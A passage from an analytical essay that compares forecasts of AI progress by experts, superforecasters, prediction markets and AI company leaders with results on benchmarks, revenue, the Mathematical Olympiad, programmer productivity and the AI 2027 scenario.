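| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

### Mathematics and programming

On FrontierMath, only 23% of the experts gave a central forecast of 90% or more for the end of 2030, so the best score passed the 2030 forecasts of about three in four experts more than four years early. The public's median forecast for 2030 was even lower, at 50%.

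Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most panellists' forecasts. The best score had already reached about 40% by the end of 2025. It was possible to foresee this, since respondents to a separate survey by the group AI Digest predicted the 2025 figure almost exactly.

Sources give different results for LiveCodeBench Pro. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that, after LEAP's survey on the subject closed in December, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problem set from the third quarter of 2025. According to a reader's comment on the article, the hard section had 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five of them. Todd gives 53% by the end of 2025 but doesn't name the problem set. Eight out of 15 problems is 53%, so Todd's figure may come from another set of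 the same size, or from a stronger system on the same set.

The experts' median for 2026 was 14%, or about two problems out of 15. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, so luck matters. A model with a one-in-three chance of solving each problem would have a standard deviation of about 12 points in its score. The same reader noted that when LEAP asked the question, the four best models had each solved only one problem, but together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five, which was therefore a smaller advance on what AI could already do than going from one problem to five would be.

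The question asks for the best score, however, so even if future problem sets are harder, the answer will be at least 33%, which was the experts' median for the end of 2030. Some panelists expected much faster progress, with a quarter of the superforecasters predicting at least 60% by 2030.

On the Millennium problems, LEAP's experts were closer to the truth than the Expert Survey's respondents. LEAP's experts gave a 20% chance of a solution by 2030, or about 4% a year, while the Expert Survey's respondents gave a 50% chance over 30 years, or just over 2% a year. Part of this difference comes from the wording, since LEAP's question also counts a solution by humans with substantial help from AI.

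A solution in 2026 settles the forecasts for both 2030 and 2040. The median forecast of 20% by 2030 has a Brier score of 0.64, which is poor, and the median of 60% by 2040 scores 0.16, which is fairly good. Both forecasts are about the same event, so they shouldn't count as independent tests. The experts also disagreed widely. For 2040, a quarter gave a probability above 81%, which scores below 0.04, and another quarter gave less than 30%, which scores above 0.49.

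### Time horizons and revenue

Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, LEAP asked for forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon. When the survey began, the best model could complete software tasks that take a skilled person 1.5 hours, with 80% success. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On May 8, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results, with an 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours.

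The experts' forecast implied that the time horizon would double about every seven months, but in METR's results it doubled before the survey closed. The forecast could still be right if no better model appeared by the end of December, but the results had already exceeded the public's median forecast. Todd predicted six hours, with a range of about five to nine, and in October considered this on track.

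The experts also seem to have expected a sharp slowdown after 2026. Their median date for a time horizon of eight hours was 2030, which allowed at least three years for the growth from 3.4 hours to eight, or about one and a quarter doublings. A forecaster who expected the seven-month pace to continue would have said 2027. These medians come from separate questions, so few experts may have had exactly this path in mind. The superforecasters' median date for eight hours was 2028 and the public's was 2037.

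Forecasts of revenue were also too low, although revenue depends on customers as much as on what AI can do. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue (what they would earn in a year at their current rate) of $90 billion by the end of 2026. The two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that describes a very rapid advance to superhuman AI, underestimated revenue. It put the largest AI company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

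Todd's median forecast for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which Todd now thinks may prove too high.

### Which group did better?

LEAP's experts and superforecasters gave similar forecasts on most questions. When they differed, the superforecasters usually expected less progress, as they had on AI in the XPT. Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress the most, and that experts did somewhat better.

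The time-horizon question doesn't fit this pattern, because the superforecasters' median forecasts implied slightly faster progress than the experts'. The superforecasters had by then seen AI beat several forecasts, and may have adjusted more than the experts did. The public expected less progress than both groups on FrontierMath and time horizons, so its forecasts were further from the results.

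Murphy and colleagues found that differences between the professional groups were small and rarely statistically significant, even though economists have a reputation for scepticism about AI and people in the industry for enthusiasm. Choosing a different kind of expert would therefore probably not have fixed the panel's forecasts.

### A threshold that AI had already crossed

Biosecurity experts also underestimated how fast AI would improve, on a question with more serious consequences. In a study that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2025, they estimated how the risk of a deadly human-caused epidemic would change if AI reached certain abilities. One of these was matching a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. Most of the experts expected this to happen after 2030, but a model had already done it by early 2025.

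The experts misjudged what AI could already do or would be able to do very soon, which is a different problem from misjudging the next five years. A person can make this mistake without having any opinion about how fast AI will improve, because nobody has yet given the best models the right test. Organisers can make it less likely by testing current models first and showing forecasters the results. However, a model that passes a written test may not be able to guide a novice through real laboratory work, so the result doesn't prove that the risk rose as much as the experts had estimated.

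### Comparisons and formal scores

These LEAP comparisons are less formal than the scores the XPT's organisers calculated. The Institute compared the panel's medians with results on LiveCodeBench Pro and time horizons before the end of 2026, when those questions resolve. The comparisons for FrontierMath scores and revenue are Todd's own reading of the record, and the Brier scores above are simple calculations from the reported probabilities. Formal validation of a proof can take several years, which may delay the official resolution of the Millennium question.

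Todd is on the panel and chose which forecasts to discuss, so they may not be representative, although they include Todd's own failures. Three of the five results fell within Todd's stated ranges, and the other two forecasts were much too low. If these ranges run from the 25th to the 75th percentile, as LEAP's do, a calibrated forecaster would expect two or three of five results to fall inside. Todd's ranges were therefore about the right width on this tiny sample, but both misses were in the same direction.

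Only some of LEAP's questions have resolved, and the early results are likely to make the panel look too cautious because, as with the XPT's Olympiad question, a forecast that is too high can't be proved wrong until its deadline. The experts' median forecasts for 2030 include self-driving cars providing 20% of ride-hailing trips in the United States, AI using 7% of the country's electricity, and 15% of adults using AI for companionship every day. Any of these could turn out to be too high.

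A few questions can't be settled by looking up a number. LEAP will decide whether progress by 2030 was "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" by asking its own panellists that year. For now, they predict what share of the panel will choose each answer, and the experts' average for "rapid" was 23%. The organisers first presented this as the probability of rapid progress, but changed the wording after a critic objected. Someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" gives the same answer as someone who sees a 23% chance that everyone will.

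Questions about the end of 2025 are a fairer test because that date has passed. In one, most panellists expected about 4% of US work hours to involve help from generative AI. Todd gives the result as 5.7%.

Even this miss is hard to interpret. LEAP had told the panellists that the share was 2% in November 2024, based on an early version of an economics paper, so they were predicting that it would double in about a year. A later version of the paper put the November 2024 share between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. If the 4.1% and 5.7% figures are comparable, the share grew by about 40%, so the panel's forecast was too low even though it overestimated the growth.

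## How did prediction markets and crowd forecasting sites do?

Surveys and panels record what people thought on the day they answered. Forecasting sites and prediction markets let people change their forecasts whenever there is news, so the forecasts should be more up to date. Their records also show how opinion changed over time.

### How the sites combine opinions

Metaculus users enter a probability, or a probability distribution for a quantity or date, instead of trading. The site combines these entries, and in 2023 it did so in two ways. Metaculus describes one as a time-weighted median, in which newer forecasts count for more. The other gave more weight to people with good records and then "extremised" the result by moving it away from 50%, for example from 70% to 78%. The usual argument for extremising is that forecasters often have different evidence. If ten people each say 70% for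 ten different reasons, someone who knew all ten reasons would probably be more confident than any of them.

Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi are markets, where the price serves as the combined forecast. Manifold uses play money called mana and gives new users 1,000 units. Users write the questions and usually resolve them, so Manifold has markets on narrow technical subjects that a commercial exchange might never list. Traders on Polymarket and Kalshi can lose real money, which gives them a stronger reason to correct a wrong price.

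Trading doesn't guarantee better forecasts than asking people. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/24/23* (2023) reports a comparison of Metaculus, which asks people for forecasts, and Manifold, where people trade, on 64 questions. Metaculus had an average Brier score of 0.084 and Manifold 0.107 (lower is better), and Metaculus did better on 48 of the questions. The comparison didn't include the real-money exchanges.

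### The AI Progress Tournament

In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned Metaculus to run a tournament on AI progress, with prize money and 111 questions with horizons of six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of them had resolved clearly. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined where the results fell within the site's weighted forecasts and found no overall bias, though errors in opposite directions had offset each other in the average.

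| Subject | Example | Forecasters' error |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best scores on tests of language or image recognition | Expected too little progress |
| Computing power | Performance of the best graphics chips per dollar | Expected too much progress |
| Research papers | Number of new papers in a branch of machine learning | Expected too many |
| Economics | Stock-market value of technology companies | Expected slightly too much, but possibly by chance |

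One explanation is that AI was improving quickly on tests while its effects elsewhere lagged behind. Prieto has doubts about this because some of the other questions had little to do with AI. One used a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the top machines had no graphics chips. The number of papers in a six-month period may depend mainly on conference deadlines. Graphics chips also became more expensive after the pandemic, probably because of shortages and demand from cryptocurrency miners, and few people could have foreseen this in 2019.

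The forecasts were also too confident. When progress fell short of the median forecast, the result was more likely to be below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, results would have fallen between the 10th and 50th percentiles four times as often as below the 10th.

The tournament's forecasts were poor by Metaculus' standards. Their average log score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all the site's resolved questions about quantities and dates. Higher scores are better, and a forecast that spreads probability evenly over the whole range of possible answers scores zero. If the scores use natural logarithms, the tournament forecasts typically gave the actual result about twice as much probability as an even spread would, while the site's forecasts gave it almost nine times as much.

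This comparison puts the tournament at a disadvantage because Prieto scored each forecast as it stood when the question closed, and many of the AI questions closed more than a year before anyone knew the answer, which is unusual on Metaculus. Prieto also found that about 70% of the forecasts beat an even spread. That is better than it sounds, because even a perfect forecast sometimes scores worse than an even spread. For example, a perfect forecast of the total of two dice gives the most probability to 7 and very little to 2 or 12. It scores worse than an even spread when the total is 2 to 4 or 10 to 12, which happens a third of the time.

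Larger crowds didn't do better in the tournament, at least between about 25 and 100 forecasters. Prieto cites a July 2021 analysis that found weak evidence that Metaculus users had overestimated the speed of AI progress, rather than being too cautious about it.

### Did Metaculus beat chance?

In March 2023, a critic calculated that Metaculus' crowd had a Brier score of 0.237 on AI questions, hardly better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Metaculus replied that the critic had used only some of the questions, and published its own analysis of all 152 AI questions that had resolved.

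| Forecast | Brier score on 64 yes-or-no questions | CRPS on 88 questions about quantities and dates |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd median | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Weighted forecast | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Always 50%, or an even spread | 0.25 | 0.172 |

Metaculus argued that 0.207 can be a good score on hard questions, since even forecasts that match the true chances score badly when those chances are close to 50%. In its simulation, a perfectly calibrated crowd with the same forecasts scored worse than 0.207 almost a quarter of the time.

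That is a fair defence of the crowd's calibration, but a perfectly calibrated forecaster can still know very little. The crowd median's skill score against the 50% baseline is 17%, and the weighted forecast's is 27%. If scores on single questions have a standard deviation of about 0.2, the standard error over 64 questions is 0.025. On that assumption, the crowd median beat the baseline by a little under two standard errors, and the weighted forecast beat it by almost three. The critic was therefore roughly right about the crowd median on yes-or-no questions, but wrong if the claim was that nobody could get useful AI forecasts from the site.

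Another analysis, *Metaculus' predictions are much better than low-information priors*, used a baseline that accounted for how often similar questions had resolved "yes". On AI questions, this baseline scored 0.248, the crowd median 0.210 and the weighted forecast 0.160. A person who always gave 54% to events that happened and 46% to events that didn't would get the crowd median's score, and one who gave 60% and 40% would get the weighted forecast's.

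The results on quantities and dates look better, with a skill score of 44% for the crowd median, but an even spread is an easier baseline to beat on these questions. If a question allows answers from 0 to 1,000 and everyone knows the answer will be below 200, any sensible forecast will do well. The weighted forecast did slightly worse than the crowd median here. A Metaculus researcher explained in the comments that the crowd had been overconfident on the questions where it did worst, and that extremising made the overconfidence worse.

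Metaculus also counted questions about company funding, export bans and AI laws, so none of these scores measures how well it forecast what AI would be able to do.

### The price of a gold medal

AI reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. At the time, Manifold's main market on whether this would happen by the end of the year had about 2,900 traders. A smaller Manifold market, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, covered only the 2025 contest.

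The table draws on saved copies of the two pages and on traders' comments. The dates on the saved copies are sometimes wrong, but the number of traders in a market can only go up, which helps to put the copies in order.

| Date | Market | Price of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | Manifold, main market | About 70% |
| January 2025 | Manifold, main market | 79% |
| End of January | Manifold, 2025 contest only | 77% |
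| Early 2025, at its highest | Manifold, main market | 81–85% |
| Between February and May | Manifold, 2025 contest only | 69% |
| Late May | Manifold, 2025 contest only | 51% |
| July 1 | Manifold, 2025 contest only | 44% |
| July 12 | Manifold, main market | 45% |

According to a forum comment written after the result, the price was about 50% a week before the announcement and about 26% just before it. Another commenter remembered a price of about 40%.

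These forecasts got worse as the announcement approached, although forecasts usually improve closer to the answer. If the price moved steadily between the dates in the table and then fell to 26%, its average Brier score from January to the announcement was about 0.15, compared with 0.55 for the final price alone.

The decline in spring had good reasons. In March, the leading public models scored below 5% on the USAMO, the contest that helps select the American team for the Olympiad. Traders pointed out that developers had mostly trained these models on problems with short answers, while the Olympiad requires full proofs. A newer Google model soon scored about 25%, still far from gold. The more obvious candidate for gold was AlphaProof, Google's specialised system, which had reached a silver-medal score in 2024 when given extra time. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*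 (2025) noted before the contest that Google had said very little about AlphaProof since then and might not publish a result at all.

The contest took place on July 15 and 16, and the price then fell because no company announced a gold medal. Suppose a trader gave gold a 50% chance and thought a successful company would announce it within a few days two times out of three. In 100 such cases, there would be no announcement in the 50 without gold and in about 17 of the 50 with gold. The chance of gold after a few days of silence would be 17 out of 67, or 25%, which is close to where the price ended up.

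The reasoning was sound but rested on a wrong assumption. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), companies that worked with the Olympiad's organisers had agreed on July 16 to keep their results private until July 28 or later. OpenAI had not joined that agreement, but it waited until after the closing ceremony because an Olympiad board member had asked it to. A company with a gold-medal score would therefore have been silent in those first few days anyway, so the silence should hardly have changed the price. OpenAI published its result on July 19, and Google followed two days later. Of the two, only Google had officially entered, as Axios reported in *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025).

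Epoch AI's analyst did better than the market on the main question, giving AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold if Google released its results. But the systems that won were general-purpose language models. The analyst had given a 60% chance that at least one such model would solve three problems, and only a 5% chance that one would find a creative solution or solve either of the two problems that are usually hardest. Both companies' models solved one of those two, although it was unusually easy that year.

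*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes a record of the median forecast of when an AI would win a gold medal, which was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later, 2028 in 2023 and 2026 in 2024. If forecasters use all the evidence they have, nobody should be able to predict which way they will change their minds next. Three moves in a row towards an earlier date could be luck on a single question, but they would also happen if forecasters kept adjusting too little to good results.

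### What exactly does the price refer to?

On Polymarket, 929 traders traded about $1 million on a contract on the same achievement. In the last recorded trades, "Yes" cost 0.1 cents despite the gold-medal scores, because the contract's rules depended on two outside competitions.

The price of such a contract combines two probabilities:

price = chance of a gold-medal score × chance that the score counts under the rules.

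Kalshi's contract had a similar clause, and at one point its "Yes" price was 30 cents while Manifold's was about 70%. When a Manifold user asked why the real-money markets were so much lower, another guessed that those markets were about open-source AI. If traders on both sites thought gold was 70% likely, Kalshi's price implied a 43% chance that a gold would count under its contract. The gap is therefore weak evidence about whether real or play money produces better forecasts.

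Polymarket used the same clause for 2026. *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026*, a record of trades, shows "Yes" at 82 cents before that summer's contest. Several AI systems then did better than any had in 2025. Official graders gave two of them perfect scores, according to a copy of Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?*, yet the price on that page was between 15 and 22 cents. The AI's success was no longer in doubt, so the price was only an estimate of whether it would count under the clause. Anyone who had read the 82 cents as the chance of a gold-medal score would have mistaken the later fall for bad news about AI.

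This is a problem for people who use prices as data. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) calls markets the most accurate source of calibrated probabilities available, and uses their prices to approximate the unknown true probabilities. That may work well for elections, where the contract rules seldom cause trouble, but an AI forecaster trained on the Olympiad contracts would learn more about Polymarket's rules than about mathematics.

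Markets judged by a person have different problems. On Manifold's main market, traders argued over whether a new model could win by solving the previous year's problems, and over how the market would resolve if nobody knew how long the AI had taken. Christiano, one of the two researchers who would decide the outcome, eventually wrote out detailed terms. Manifold also ran a version with prizes, but closed it without a winner because the criteria weren't good enough for that purpose.

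Small changes in wording produced very different prices. Manifold's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal* was at 12% with nine traders. In a similar market, Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal*, the creator rejected the idea that clever instructions had brought a public model up to gold. The creator argued that the instructions probably relied on knowing the solutions, and offered to pay "Yes" bettors twice their lost winnings if the same instructions worked on the 2026 problems.

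### Few traders and long waits

Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything?* (2026) reports that Polymarket and Kalshi now handle billions of dollars in trades each month. But Polymarket's 2026 Olympiad contract had attracted only about $10,000 in about nine months. In a market that small, a trader who spots a mistake can't earn much by correcting it. Kalshi's Olympiad contract drew $88,019 in trades, still little compared with the pay of the people who understand the subject best.

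A small crowd can be accurate. Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* had 22 forecasters and a final displayed estimate of 42.4%, less than two points above the actual score of 40.7%. Some of that accuracy may come from late updates, although respondents to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* survey made an equally good forecast much earlier. Some of Manifold's small markets also look sensible in hindsight. The eight traders in *Will an AI score 1st place on International Math Olympiad (IMO) 2025?* put the chance at 11%, and it didn't happen. *Google beats OpenAI in the IMO 2025?* stood at 48%, and the companies tied. These cases are too few to show that such markets are calibrated.

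A further problem with questions about the distant future is that a bet ties up money until the question resolves. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening in the next five years, and traders can earn 4% a year elsewhere. A "No" contract has a 99% chance of paying $1, but only after five years, so it is worth about 81 cents today. If "Yes" costs 15 cents, "No" costs 85, so traders have no reason to buy "No" even though "Yes" is priced at 15 times the true chance. A "Yes" contract is worth just under a cent, so traders have no reason to buy it either unless its price falls below that. Any "Yes" price between about 1 and 19 cents could therefore persist.

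An exchange can reduce this problem by paying interest on traders' money. Manifold instead lends traders mana while they wait, and in early 2025 one trader said these loans meant that a delay in settling the Olympiad market would cost little. The cost of waiting greatly affects prices on what AI will do in the 2030s, but it matters much less for a contract that ends in six months, so it can't explain the low price in July 2025.

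### Traders who already know the answer

AI companies know their own results before the public does, and some employees have apparently bet on them. Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed an employee for using confidential information to trade on prediction markets. An analytics firm had found 77 suspicious positions on OpenAI-related events across 60 accounts. In the hours before OpenAI announced its web browser, 13 new accounts bet a total of more than $309,000. Hively's *FBI Claims Google Employee Won Over $1M On Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that in June 2026 US authorities charged a Google employee with insider trading on Polymarket.

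Insider trading can make prices more accurate because it reveals what the company knows. But other traders may stay away if they expect to lose to insiders. And if a market is right a few hours before a launch, its price may only reflect inside information, in which case its good score isn't evidence of how well it forecasts next year's events. Some readers of *A Manifold market leaked the AI extinction statement* raised this problem. The market had correctly indicated that a public statement on AI risk was coming, and they objected that a person who has already seen an announcement isn't predicting it.

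In the Olympiad case, private knowledge didn't stop the price from falling. People at Google and OpenAI knew about their gold-medal scores before the announcements, but they could win only mana on Manifold, and OpenAI's result surprised even many of its own researchers. Rumours may have pushed the price the wrong way. One Manifold trader bet on "No" after hearing an interview with Terence Tao, thinking Tao might have inside information that AI couldn't solve the problems in time.

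### Can anyone beat the market?

If market prices reflected all available information, nobody could consistently make money from them except by luck or inside knowledge. In 2026, a founder of an AI forecasting start-up told Astral Codex Ten that its system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another founder reported beating Kalshi and Polymarket by a wide margin. People whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it at a conference. Dominus' check of 527 forecasters found none that clearly beat the market price. Even if the founders' profits came from skill, they wouldn't show that prices on AI questions were wrong, because a trading program can be limited to the subjects with the worst prices.

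## What did forecasters get right or overestimate?

Many forecasts of AI progress were too low, but others were accurate and some were too high. Participants in the XPT greatly overestimated progress in green technology, and Metaculus users overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. A survey about 2025 gives a more detailed picture of AI forecasts because the same people forecast benchmark scores, company revenue and public opinion.

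### The AI Digest survey

According to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), the group ran its survey from November 30, 2024, to January 20, 2025, and kept 421 respondents after filtering the data. Most chose to take part after seeing the survey in the group's newsletter or on X, so they were not a cross-section of experts. Epoch AI reports that 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, but four in five of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

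| Question about the end of 2025 | Starting value in the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (tasks from professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
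| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

A score of 0 on RE-Bench matches the code the AI starts with, and a score of 1 matches human experts. The 1.13 result comes from one Google model on five of the benchmark's seven problems, so the true best score may have been higher.

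The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost perfect, partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%, which was above the median of the forecasts made before the announcement. People who answered later gave much higher forecasts. The early median turned out too low and the later one too high, and these errors largely cancelled out in the combined median. The 24% was also a misleading starting point for later respondents because it came from OpenAI's own tests. Epoch AI, whose tests were used to judge the forecasts, measured 18.7% for o3.

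Forecasters overestimated progress on only one benchmark in the survey, SWE-bench Verified. They reasoned that AI companies worked hard to improve their scores on it, and that scores usually climb quickly until they approach the maximum. Epoch AI thinks these were good arguments and is puzzled that they failed. It has run many models on the benchmark, and 87% of the problems have been solved by at least one model. The median forecast was slightly higher than that, so it required a single model to do better than all of those models combined.

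On Cybench, AI Digest had told respondents that the best score so far was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%. Respondents expected a gain of 27 points. The same gain from 45% would have put their forecast at 72% and halved their error. Many also thought that companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test.

Just over a third of AI Digest's respondents added ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Across the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of these ranges contained it, from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified. That is close to ideal, although five related outcomes in one year are a small test. Steinhardt's paid forecasters had done far worse on MATH and MMLU, but AI Digest's respondents had to look only a year ahead, and most of them already expected fast progress, so they would have looked bad if progress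 had been slow. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the others but were no more accurate overall.

Respondents' ranges for revenue contained the actual figure only 58% of the time, partly because AI Digest's starting figure used an August 2024 number for OpenAI. The correct total for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, which would have given at most about $19 billion even from the correct starting figure, whereas revenue grew almost fivefold. LEAP's superforecasters later underestimated revenue too.

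Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance of a "medium" rating for cybersecurity and 65% for a "medium" rating for autonomy, and both happened. They gave a 30% chance of a "high" rating for helping people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counts this as having happened, but AI Digest had written earlier that it couldn't settle the question because OpenAI had changed its rating system in April 2025. The median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26 if the weapons question is included, which is slightly worse than always saying 50%, and a respectable 0.14 if it is left out.

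### METR's experiment with programmers

Forecasters' overestimate was much clearer when they predicted how much AI would help skilled people at work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025 with 16 programmers, who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed real tasks from these projects and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task.

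METR also described the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts and offered them up to $50 or $100 for an accurate forecast. The programmers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

| Source of the figure | Effect of AI on working time |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Programmers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
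| Programmers' estimate after the trial | 20% less |
| Measured effect | 19% more |

The confidence interval for AI's effect ran from 2% to 39% more time, so the forecasts were wrong even about the direction. Yet the programmers were good at judging which tasks would take longest. Their estimates correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, both with AI and without it. They had years of feedback on how long their work took, but they never did the same task with and without AI, so they couldn't see how much time AI had saved or added.

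Screen recordings suggest that with AI, the programmers spent less time writing code and looking things up, but more time writing instructions, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They also knew their projects extremely well, including unwritten rules that the AI had no way to learn. Earlier experiments on simpler or more artificial tasks had found time savings of 21% and 56%, and the experts may have assumed that these would carry over.

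Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI may help much more. The tools also improved soon afterwards. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero.

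The true savings were probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30–50% of those METR surveyed had held back some tasks for the same reason. One programmer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis of the data, estimates a saving of about 20% using assumptions chosen to favour a large effect. The experts' forecast of 38% was clearly wrong for early 2025, but we can't tell from the second experiment whether it was also wrong for 2026.

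Surveys avoid the problem of missing tasks but again rely on people's own estimates, which can be wishful. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The same people thought AI had made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. These figures can differ because people can save a lot of time on low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an unnecessary interactive chart. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group.

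### What company leaders said would happen soon

The heads of AI companies see new models months before the public does, which should help them forecast. They also raise money from investors, which gives them a reason to exaggerate.

One well-known miss was about programming. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within a year. In October 2025, he said that the 90% figure had come true inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. It had not for programmers in general. In February 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's coding tool produced about 4% of the changes on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. That figure leaves out other tools and AI-written code that people submitted under their own names, but it is hard to reconcile with AI writing almost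 all code.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in January 2025 that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Programmers adopted agents quickly, and Anthropic's coding tool was earning more than $500 million a year by September. Agents for everyday errands, such as booking travel, had trouble attracting users. Altman was partly right, but too early if he meant most kinds of office work.

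Altman did better in June 2025, when he predicted that systems capable of finding new insights would probably arrive in 2026. AI's mathematical discoveries in 2026 bore out both his prediction and Eric Schmidt's. Company revenue forecasts were sometimes close too. Anthropic reportedly projected annualised revenue of $1 billion by the end of 2024 and reached about $0.9 billion.

Todd concludes that company leaders were almost the only people who were too optimistic about recent progress, and only slightly. Reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked fairly well. Amodei's 90% forecast fits this rule for Anthropic, where it took about seven months to come true. It took at least 11 months for the whole software industry.

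The rule is a judgment made in hindsight, and it depends on which predictions people remember and how they interpret loose wording. Leaders rarely give probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them. Still, being late by a factor of up to three is a modest error compared with some errors in the other direction. For example, AI solved a Millennium problem in about a seventeenth of the time implied by the Expert Survey's 50% date.

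Todd's rule also doesn't apply to predictions about the more distant future. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) points out that by April 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. The three leaders didn't all mean the same thing by AGI, and the five years aren't over.

### How AI 2027 has held up

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues included many numbers so that people could check it later. In February 2026 they graded its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, a report from their organisation, the AI Futures Project.

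| Prediction | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's value reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading American company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

They expressed the results as a pace, where 100% means that events match the scenario's timeline and 50% means that they take twice as long. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April. It took about six months to reach $500 billion instead of the predicted two, a pace of roughly a third. The pace for all the numerical predictions was about 65% when each subject was weighted equally and 75% when each of the 15 predictions was. The second figure is higher because seven of the predictions were about computing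 power, which was mostly on schedule. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule too, including that agents would be impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice.

A pace below 100% doesn't make *AI 2027* a bad forecast. In its story, AGI arrives in the single year its authors considered most likely, but their median dates were somewhat later, so they thought events would probably move more slowly than in the story. Although they graded their own work, they published an unflattering figure and disclosed an error in one of their original graphs.

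Opinions of the scenario have changed repeatedly. In November 2025, after its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his forecast to later dates, Marcus declared in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI would not come in 2027. By April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) was moving the dates earlier again because AI agents had improved at programming faster than the forecasters expected. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the overall pace of progress at 70–90% of the scenario's.

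Then METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers a speedup of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times possible. Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment.

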